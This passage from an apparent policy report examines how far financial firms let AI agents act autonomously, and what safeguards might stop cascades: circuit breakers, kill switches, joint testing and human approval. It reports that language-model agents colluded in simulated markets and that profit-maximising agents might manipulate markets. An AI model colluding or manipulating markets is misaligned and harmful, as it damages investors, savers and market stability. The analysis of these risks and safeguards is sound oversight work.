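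| Act within rules set in advance | Move cash whenever the balance passes a fixed limit | 46% |
| Act alone on some matters and ask about others | Choose when to move cash, but ask about large sums | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little supervision | Manage the cash while staff review the results later | 2% |

The 2% represents only two of the 105 firms, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within the next year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). These percentages greatly understate how much trading is automated, because conventional trading algorithms place orders without anyone's approval.

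The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2% for full autonomy, but it counted uses of AI instead of firms. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reported that 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making. If a hundred firms each had fifty uses of AI, and two of the firms each made one use fully autonomous, that would be 2% of firms but only 0.04% of uses. The matching figures therefore do not show that autonomy has stayed the same.

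### Shared suppliers

Financial firms increasingly buy their most important AI systems from other companies. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported with cloud and computing companies. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网).

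*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special feature in the European Central Bank's November stability review, draws on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the feature concludes that a common supplier can expose institutions to the same risk even if they use AI for different tasks. For example, if one bank uses a model to assess loans and another uses it to detect fraud, a faulty update could disrupt both at the same time, even if their systems never interact.

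Shared suppliers are weaker evidence that agents will make the same decisions, because two firms can rent servers from the same company and run different models on them. In 2024, the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of reported model suppliers, compared with 73% for the top three cloud suppliers. Buying from more companies might not make decisions more varied, since Ross and colleagues found that trading models from different companies resembled each other about as much as models from the same one.

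The ECB feature also includes evidence that people are handing more work to AI. On Anthropic's Claude.ai, the share of task-related conversations that the company classed as automation rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. This is only indirect evidence about agents, because a chatbot can write a whole report unaided without moving any money. About 20% of EU businesses used some form of AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year. Weistroffer warns that surveys define AI differently and question different groups, and calls for better data.

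### What the surveys miss

Firms decide for themselves what counts as an agent and how autonomous it is. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all firms surveyed, compared with the 2% that reported broad autonomy in the British survey. Different samples may explain some of the gap, but the definition of autonomy could explain most of it, because the British figure is at least 46% if acting within fixed rules counts.

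The number of firms is also a poor measure of how much money agents control. The two British firms with broadly autonomous agents could be small brokers or large market makers, which would affect the market very differently.

Firms can report only what they know about, and employees may connect agents to company accounts without asking. Although 94% of the firms that answered in full had company-wide AI policies, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, so many firms might not notice when this happens.

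Surveys of the agents that banks deploy also miss customers' own agents, which can move money between banks that have deployed none. In November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts and had no way to verify that the customers had authorised them. He did not say how many accounts were involved.

Data on government and military agents are much poorer. American federal agencies publish lists of their AI uses, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to list theirs individually. No government appears to publish figures on how many military systems can act without approval.

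### What central bankers fear

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned on 30 June 2026 that AI agents could cause a market meltdown by all responding in the same way. She is concerned that firms may train their agents in similar ways on similar data, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). If prices fell, the agents could then all sell before anyone had time to intervene. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that Breeden suggested regulators might need new rules and that the Bank is exploring "kill switches" for trading.

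This fear is based on models and on an analogy with human herd behaviour. Simulations show that language models' trades can be strongly correlated. Hardly any language models trade on their own yet, so nobody has observed the effect in a real market.

Barr gave a similar warning in a speech on 16 November (Barr, 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). He added that a flaw shared by several models, or false information fed to them, could disrupt markets more widely (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*). He also said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, which agrees with the British survey. In a speech in February 2025, he had warned that agents told to maximise profit might converge on manipulating the market together (Fitzgerald, 2025, *Top Fed official says AI’s short-term potential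 is overhyped*).

Jonathan Hall is a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. In November he warned that AI trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In a 2024 speech, he had suggested that a trading program might learn to make markets more turbulent because turbulence is profitable.

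The evidence that AI agents collude comes from simulated markets. The fear that they will withdraw liquidity is based more on analogy with older programs, such as those that stopped trading during the 2010 flash crash. AI agents might stay in the market longer than those programs did, or leave sooner.

The committee's own assessment, published on 26 November, is more measured. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited so far. It warns that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent works as intended, and it wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. To get better evidence, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, on Project Logos, which puts AI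 portfolio managers into simulated markets.

People in the industry are also worried about AI. In April, the Bank of England reported a significant rise in the number of firms that considered AI the hardest risk to manage (Davidson, 2026, *BoE Finds More Finance Firms Challenged By AI*). The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported that about 87% of respondents in the Federal Reserve's latest stability report named AI as a main risk (*AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提*, 2026). AI also worries investors because of cyberattacks and the high share prices of AI companies, so neither result measures concern about interacting agents.

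### A deposit run by household agents

Barr's most specific scenario is a bank run that develops within minutes. A bank lends out most of its customers' deposits, so a run can make even a sound bank fail.

Most people leave their money where it is because moving it is a nuisance. Suppose moving savings costs a customer c in time and trouble, and the customer would lose L if the bank failed. If p is the chance of failure, moving is worthwhile when

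p × L > c, or p > c / L.

A household with £10,000 in fully insured deposits might still lose £100 through a week's delay and missed bills if its bank failed. If moving the money takes an hour that the household values at £20, doing so makes sense only when the chance of failure is above 20%. An AI agent that can move it for 10p lowers that threshold to 0.1%.

Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and can pay out £2 billion immediately. AI agents manage a quarter of the deposits, or £2.5 billion.

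1. A rival bank offers an extra half a percentage point of interest. That is worth £50 a year to each household, and the agents told to look for better rates move £1 billion.
2. The bank pays, which leaves it with £1 billion available. News sites report the unusual withdrawals.
3. The other agents have instructions to keep their households' savings safe. They estimate a 0.5% chance that the bank will fail, well above their threshold, and try to withdraw the remaining £1.5 billion.
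4. The bank is £500 million short. It has to find the money within minutes, and its difficulties make further withdrawals more sensible.

Every agent followed its instructions and acted in its household's interest. Nobody intended the run, and the agents did not need to communicate or use the same model to cause it.

If agents had managed less than a fifth of the deposits, the bank could have paid out all of that money without borrowing, provided other customers stayed calm. The danger therefore depends heavily on the share of deposits that agents can move without approval, which no regulator appears to publish.

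In a bank run in March 2023, human customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. But most of that money was above the insurance limit and belonged to companies in a closely connected industry. Insured households have much less to fear, so the case shows more about how fast modern payments are than about how household agents would behave.

*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and customers' inertia also make such a run unlikely any time soon. An agent may need to open an account elsewhere, pass identity checks and stay within transfer limits. Some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to accounts. A central bank could also lend a sound bank enough to meet the withdrawals, though it would have less time to arrange the loan.

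Agents might even calm a run by telling their owners that their savings are insured. But language-model investors were hard to predict as a group in the experiment on fund withdrawals, so we can't assume that agents would make runs more or less frequent, even if they made them faster.

### Three views of the danger

Hammond, Reid and their colleagues hold that interacting agents create a distinct danger that tests of single agents miss. The deposit run fits this view because a tester examining any one agent would find that it protected its household's savings.

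People who hold this view find the low figures for autonomy only modestly reassuring. Once a firm has connected an agent to its accounts, it may only need to change some settings to give the agent more freedom, and competition could push many firms to do so at about the same time.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to reorganise their work to benefit from it. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes have serious consequences, which gives institutions time to adapt. They favour policies that make society more resilient to unforeseen failures. They have also argued that safety depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. They can therefore accept that tests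 of single systems miss things, but they have more confidence in the protections around those systems.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

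However, adoption can be much faster when a product needs little reorganisation. For example, many German petrol stations appear to have adopted pricing software within a few months in 2017. Households can also connect an agent to their accounts without waiting for a bank's risk committee to approve it. Slow adoption also does not show that institutions can contain failures, because they have faced few of this kind.

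A more optimistic group expects agents to improve markets and negotiations. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could greatly reduce the cost of finding, negotiating and enforcing deals, though they also warn of problems such as congestion. Suppose a drummer would pay up to £30 to practise on Sunday afternoon, and a neighbour would go out for £20. A deal at £25 would leave each £5 better off. Few neighbours would have an awkward negotiation for that, but their agents could arrange it for pennies.

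Some central bankers see benefits too. *Fed's Waller sees transformative potential in AI payments* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller thinks AI could make payments more efficient and secure, while creating new risks. Another governor, Lisa Cook, described a laboratory experiment by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (Cook, 2026). The AI agents made more rational investment decisions than people and were less inclined to follow the crowd, which could mean fewer bubbles.

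That result does not remove Breeden's worry, since agents that ignore each other can still all sell at once. Hansen and Lee also found that instructing the agents to maximise profit could lead them to follow the crowd.

The same behaviour can bring both the benefits and the danger. In the bank run example, the agents that moved £1 billion for a better rate earned their owners an extra £5 million a year. When banks can no longer count on customers to leave their money where it is, they have to offer better rates, but their deposits can also leave faster.

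### What would tell the three views apart

Present levels of adoption fit all three views, but their holders should expect different things as agents spread:

| Observation | A distinct danger | A normal technology | Better markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' permissions for agents | Widen faster than joint testing | Widen slowly, starting with low-risk tasks | Widen where agents save money |
| Joint tests of agents that passed thorough individual tests | Reveal serious new failures | Reveal failures that ordinary controls can stop | Often produce better deals than people reach |
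| Trading during a shock | Becomes more alike across firms | Stays within limits that institutions can manage | Returns prices to normal sooner |
| The years after an incident | Similar failures appear elsewhere | Firms and regulators make repeats rarer | Gains continue to exceed losses |

Joint tests are the most useful of these because researchers can run them before a crisis. The case for a distinct danger would be much weaker if better individual testing caught nearly all the failures that joint tests revealed. If serious failures remained, institutions would need to use the time that slow adoption gives them to test agents together.

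Trading during a shock would be stronger evidence about real markets, but regulators would need to know which orders came from AI agents and which models those agents used. Without that information, they could not tell whether the agents sold together because their models were similar or because the news was bad.

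## Tests of safeguards against cascades

A safeguard can stop a cascade by interrupting one step, without fixing every agent. It can, for instance, reject a bad order before it reaches the market or keep a falling price from triggering more sales. Circuit breakers have the longest record of any such safeguard.

### How price bands and trading halts work

In 2013 American exchanges introduced a price band for individual shares, in response to the flash crash of 2010. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, describe the procedure, which for a falling price works like this:

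1. A central system averages the share's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price.
2. Nobody can trade outside a band around that price, typically 5% either way for large companies.
3. If the lowest sell offer drops to the bottom of the band and buyers will only pay less, a 15-second wait begins.
4. If those offers are still there when the wait ends, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and reopens with an auction.

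If the reference price is $40, nobody can sell below $38, so Accenture's shares could no longer drop to a penny within minutes, as they did in 2010.

A market-wide halt stops trading in all American shares and share options for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% triggers another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

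Price bands keep absurd prices from reaching other programs, and halts give buyers time to arrive. Neither changes how the programs respond to a falling price. If the programs resume trading with the same instructions and there are no more buyers than before, the loop gain will be as high as it was.

Moise and Flaherty, who worked for the SEC, found that prices tended to move back inside the old band after a pause. This suggests that many pauses responded to brief shortages of buyers or sellers, as their designers intended. But exchanges did not cancel fewer trades than under the simpler pauses the bands replaced. Cancellations fell at first, although they also fell for shares that the bands did not yet cover.

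### August 2015: many pauses and no halt

On the morning of 24 August 2015, the S&P 500 fund SPY fell 7.8% within five minutes of opening. A 7% fall should have halted the whole market, but the official index showed a fall of only 5.2%. An SEC staff note, reposted as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, explains that the index used prices from each company's main exchange. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, and the index still used Friday's closing prices for the others. If half of an index has fallen by 8% and the other half still shows the last close, the index appears to have fallen by 4%.

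The price bands, by contrast, caused more than 1,000 trading pauses in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*. Arbitrageurs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns, but they can't do so safely if trading in the fund or those shares may stop at any moment. The pauses may therefore have driven away some of the traders who would have steadied prices.

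Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of standing orders, so the pauses were not the original cause. In the opening minutes, standing orders near the current price were more than 90% below normal for these products. Exchanges later put each security's main exchange in charge of reopening it, to make repeated pauses less likely (the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (2017) gives the timetable).

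### January 2016: China's four-day experiment

China introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% threshold at 1:33, six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed.

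The regulator suspended the rule that night. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but that its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) also conclude that the halts did not stabilise the market and that they delayed price adjustment.

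Many people blamed the magnet effect, a rush to sell before a halt. Suppose a fund has to sell some shares today and would normally spread the sale over the afternoon. If the index is down 6.5% and the market will close if the fall reaches 7%, the fund has good reason to sell them all immediately. Other sellers reason the same way, and together they push the fall to 7%, which makes the safeguard part of a positive feedback loop.

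In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for a rush to trade before a circuit breaker halts the market, using second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a threshold, sudden jumps in the futures price, especially downward ones, became significantly more likely. The overall chance of another price fall did not increase, and neither did ordinary volatility. Traders were more eager to trade immediately, while the supply of standing orders hardly changed. In a comparison period without circuit breakers, jumps were no more likely at the same distance from the threshold.

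That is fairly good evidence of a magnet effect, but it comes from only four trading days. Investors had another reason to sell. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) points out that a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire.

China's design repeated an American mistake. On 27 October 1997, a 4.54% fall in the Dow triggered a 30-minute halt. Prices kept falling when trading resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day, with the Dow down about 7%. American officials and exchanges concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have encouraged selling. The next year they raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. China's thresholds were almost the same as those the United States had abandoned, and its market was more volatile. According to BOFIT, the thresholds would have stopped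 trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone.

### March 2020: four halts in eight trading days

The American breakers in their present form had their first real test when the pandemic began. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021) gives these figures for the S&P 500:

| Date in March 2020 | Start of the halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
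|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 | 8.01% | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 | 12.18% | 12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 | 9.83% | 5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon became steadier. But the group consisted of the exchanges, the industry's regulator and advisers from trading firms, so it was judging its members' own rules. It also could not observe what would have happened on those days without the halts.

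*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to isolate the effect of the halts by comparing changes across shares and times. It finds that volatility, trading costs and trading volume all rose immediately after trading resumed, and that buyers returned especially to the shares that had fallen most. The halts therefore seem to have attracted buyers, but also to have made trading more volatile and expensive for a few minutes.

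None of this shows that a halt can stop a cascade among programs, because prices fell in March 2020 mainly in response to real news about the pandemic, which a pause in trading couldn't change.

#### Evidence against the magnet effect

The working group found no magnet effect either. It argues that prices were not drawn to 7%, because the index kept falling after each halt. This argument is weak, because the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for traders to rush to sell. The 13% threshold is a better test. On 16 March the index came within one percentage point of it and then moved away from it.

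Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, also found that trading slowed as prices approached a threshold, even when the exchange kept the threshold secret. Fear of a known limit therefore can't explain the slowdown.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, volatility rises sharply as the market approaches a halt, and they report that market data support this.

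Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement. A trader caught by a 15-minute halt loses little, but one locked in overnight could lose a great deal. The clearest signs of a rush come from China in 2016 and New York in 1997, where the next threshold was close and would end trading for the day. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that, in theory, the magnet effect is weaker when a halt is triggered by volatility instead of a fixed price fall.

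AI agents could make the effect stronger or weaker. An agent that knows the rules can calculate exactly when selling early pays off, and thousands of copies might sell at the same moment. No study has yet measured this.

### Korea's pause for programs alone

South Korea's exchange halts all trading when its KOSPI index falls by 8%. A separate rule, the "sidecar", is the closest existing equivalent to a kill switch for AI traders. It suspends only program trading (automated orders for baskets of shares) for five minutes after index futures have fallen 5% for at least a minute.

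The sidecar has not prevented larger falls. On 28 July 2026 the exchange used it in early trading, but by 10:16 a.m. the KOSPI had fallen 8.04% and triggered a full halt (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The exchange used it again on 5 November (The Korea Times, *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026) and halted the whole market the next morning, for the tenth time that year (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

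Investors had many reasons to sell on those days, including rising oil prices in July and the American midterm results in November. The falls might have been worse without the sidecar. To find out, researchers would have to compare days when futures fell slightly more than 5% with days when they fell slightly less.

### Checks inside trading firms

A firm can stop a bad order before it reaches anyone else. Since 2011 the SEC's Market Access Rule has required American brokers to reject orders that are obviously wrong or exceed set financial limits. Knight Capital failed a year later, partly because its controls did not work together. The account that collected unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders.

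In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created a $444 billion order. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. European share prices briefly dropped. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

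Automatic limits can greatly reduce the size of an error, but warnings that people can dismiss are much weaker. Both work only if an order looks wrong by itself, but the mutual fund's sale in 2010 was what the fund intended. Position limits, which cap how much one firm can hold, have a similar weakness because they don't stop many firms from selling together. In 2010 they may even have halted arbitrage.

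### Kill switches for AI trading

A kill switch cancels a program's orders and stops it from sending more. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. The Bank of England is considering whether the whole market needs something similar.

In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a Bank of England deputy governor asked whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not say that they do. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to Popowicz (2026).

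The difficulty is that agents may be buying as well as selling. Suppose all traders together want to sell 1,000 contracts in the next minute and buy 700. The totals could arise in two ways:

| | Agents sell | Agents buy | Others sell | Others buy | Gap after switching off the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents drive the fall | 600 | 200 | 400 | 500 | 100 more purchases than sales |
| Agents cushion the fall | 200 | 600 | 800 | 100 | 700 more sales than purchases |

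Switching off the agents ends the fall in one case and more than doubles the shortage of buyers in the other. Someone who saw only total orders could not tell the two cases apart. A market-wide halt avoids this problem because it stops both buyers and sellers.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause trouble. An arbitrageur's agent might have bought futures but not yet sold the matching shares, leaving its owner exposed to any further fall in prices. A switch that let agents reduce their holdings but not add to them would limit this damage, though it would not help if they all needed to sell.

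The Bank of England has begun work that could show when a switch would help. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and said it was running simulations of herding. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes the Bank's joint work with the BIS and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. Researchers plan to compare language-model agents with fixed-rule agents under the same conditions to see what makes agents' decisions more alike, and to test interventions in the agents' behaviour. The team launched the project in June and does not appear to have published any results.

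### Measures for agents in general

Researchers and regulators have proposed several measures that would apply outside finance too. Some are already in use, but hardly anyone has tested whether they stop cascades:

| Measure | What it could prevent | Use so far | Tests against group failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying agents and owners | Delay in finding which agents to stop | Orders in EU markets, some online shopping | None known |
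| Logging | Repeats of a failure nobody understood | Orders for American shares | None known |
| Liability | Careless release of agents | Claims over single systems | None known |
| Varied models or rules | Correlated behaviour | No planned use known | Simulations |
| Joint testing | Surprises when agents first meet | Exchanges and a few stress tests | Simulations |
| Monitoring with penalties | Collusion | Ordinary market supervision | Simulations |

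Trading firms in the EU must record which algorithm was behind each order. In October 2025, Visa introduced a system that lets a shop check a digital signature from a customer's shopping agent. The signature can establish who is responsible for the agent, but not whether the agent will behave well when it interacts with many others.

After 2010 the SEC ordered exchanges to build a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks each order for American shares from start to finish, including any cancellation. The database would not have supplied the records of cancelled orders that were missing from the best study of the 2010 crash, because it does not cover futures.

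Liability works best when one system is clearly at fault. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new law that makes software companies liable for some kinds of harm from defective products. Neither the ruling nor the law would help much after a bank run in which every household's agent followed its instructions, because no defective agent would be to blame.

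In Kohli's simulation of wealth managers, varying the agents' risk rules worked well against cascades, but adding more model providers did not. Nobody has tried either safeguard against cascades in a real market.

#### What joint tests have found

Joint tests have been useful even without AI. American exchanges rehearse market-wide trading halts together four times a year. While preparing a rehearsal in June 2019, they found they had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20% fall. Each plan was reasonable, but together they would have caused confusion. The exchanges agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, according to the MWCB Working Group.

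Breeden also points to the Bank's experience with stress tests in which firms respond over several rounds as they learn what others are doing. In one such exercise with about fifty firms, some funds expected to borrow more in a crisis than the banks were willing to lend them. Examining the funds alone would not have revealed this.

Developers of AI agents are much further behind. The 2025 AI Agent Index, in which university researchers examined thirty prominent agents, found no information about outside testing for 23 of them, let alone tests with other companies' agents.

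#### Rules with and without enforcement

*Institutional AI* (January 2026) compared ways to prevent collusion among language models acting as companies in a simulated market. With no rules, severe collusion occurred in half the runs. Telling the models in writing not to collude made no reliable difference. When a program looked for signs of coordination, recorded them in a permanent log and applied penalties, severe collusion fell to about 6% of runs.

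The result suggests that enforcement matters more than instructions, at least for these models. But the enforcing program could watch the whole market and punish any company in it, which is rarely possible in practice. Testers also need many runs to measure such effects. In the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt, runs with the same setup varied so much that a useless safeguard could easily seem to work in one or two.

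### The limits of human approval

Requiring a person to approve every action should in principle break any feedback loop, but people are slow to review actions and tend to approve them.

The trading halts of March 2020 show how slow even well-prepared people can be. Share exchanges stopped trading automatically, but staff at the Chicago exchange had to halt futures trading by hand. They were already on a conference call with the other exchanges when the threshold was reached, and they still took about a minute each time. Some 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime. At the worst point of the 2010 crash, high-frequency traders traded several times that number in 14 seconds.

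The number of actions also makes human review difficult. If a firm's agents take 1,000 actions an hour and a careful check takes 20 seconds, the firm needs at least six people who do nothing but check. Breeden says that relying on a human in the loop for every action "is unlikely to be realistic".

People also accept wrong advice on questions they would have answered correctly alone. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists were trained specialists who had time to look, unlike the Patriot crew that approved the launch against a British plane.

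Users often stop approving each step as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising its work.

Supervision like this may work for one agent writing code, where the user can undo a mistake. It is less promising for a cascade, because each supervisor sees only one agent, and that agent may look sensible. Approval is most useful for rare, large or irreversible actions, when a delay would do little harm and the reviewer has some independent information. Stanislav Petrov, for example, had reason to doubt the satellite warning and could check it against ground radar.

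### Who has the power to stop everyone

An exchange can halt trading for all its members at once and cancel trades afterwards. But the halts of March 2020 needed close cooperation, because shares, options and futures trade on different exchanges. Crypto exchanges have no common halt, which is one reason prices on them could drift so far apart in October 2025.

A platform can suspend accounts or slow the spread of a post, and Wikipedia's administrators can block a faulty bot. But a platform controls only its own site, so a swarm that loses its accounts there can continue on another. It can also register new accounts; one agent opened half a million on Moltbook. Deleting a post also does not undo its effect on people who have read it.

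No exchange or administrator can halt rival armed forces. A government can switch off its own weapons, but doing so alone during a fight could leave it defenceless, so neither side wants to go first. Rivals can instead agree on rules in advance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their warships would signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other. The agreement made misread signals less likely, though it gave nobody the power to stop both navies. No comparable agreement appears to exist for autonomous weapons.
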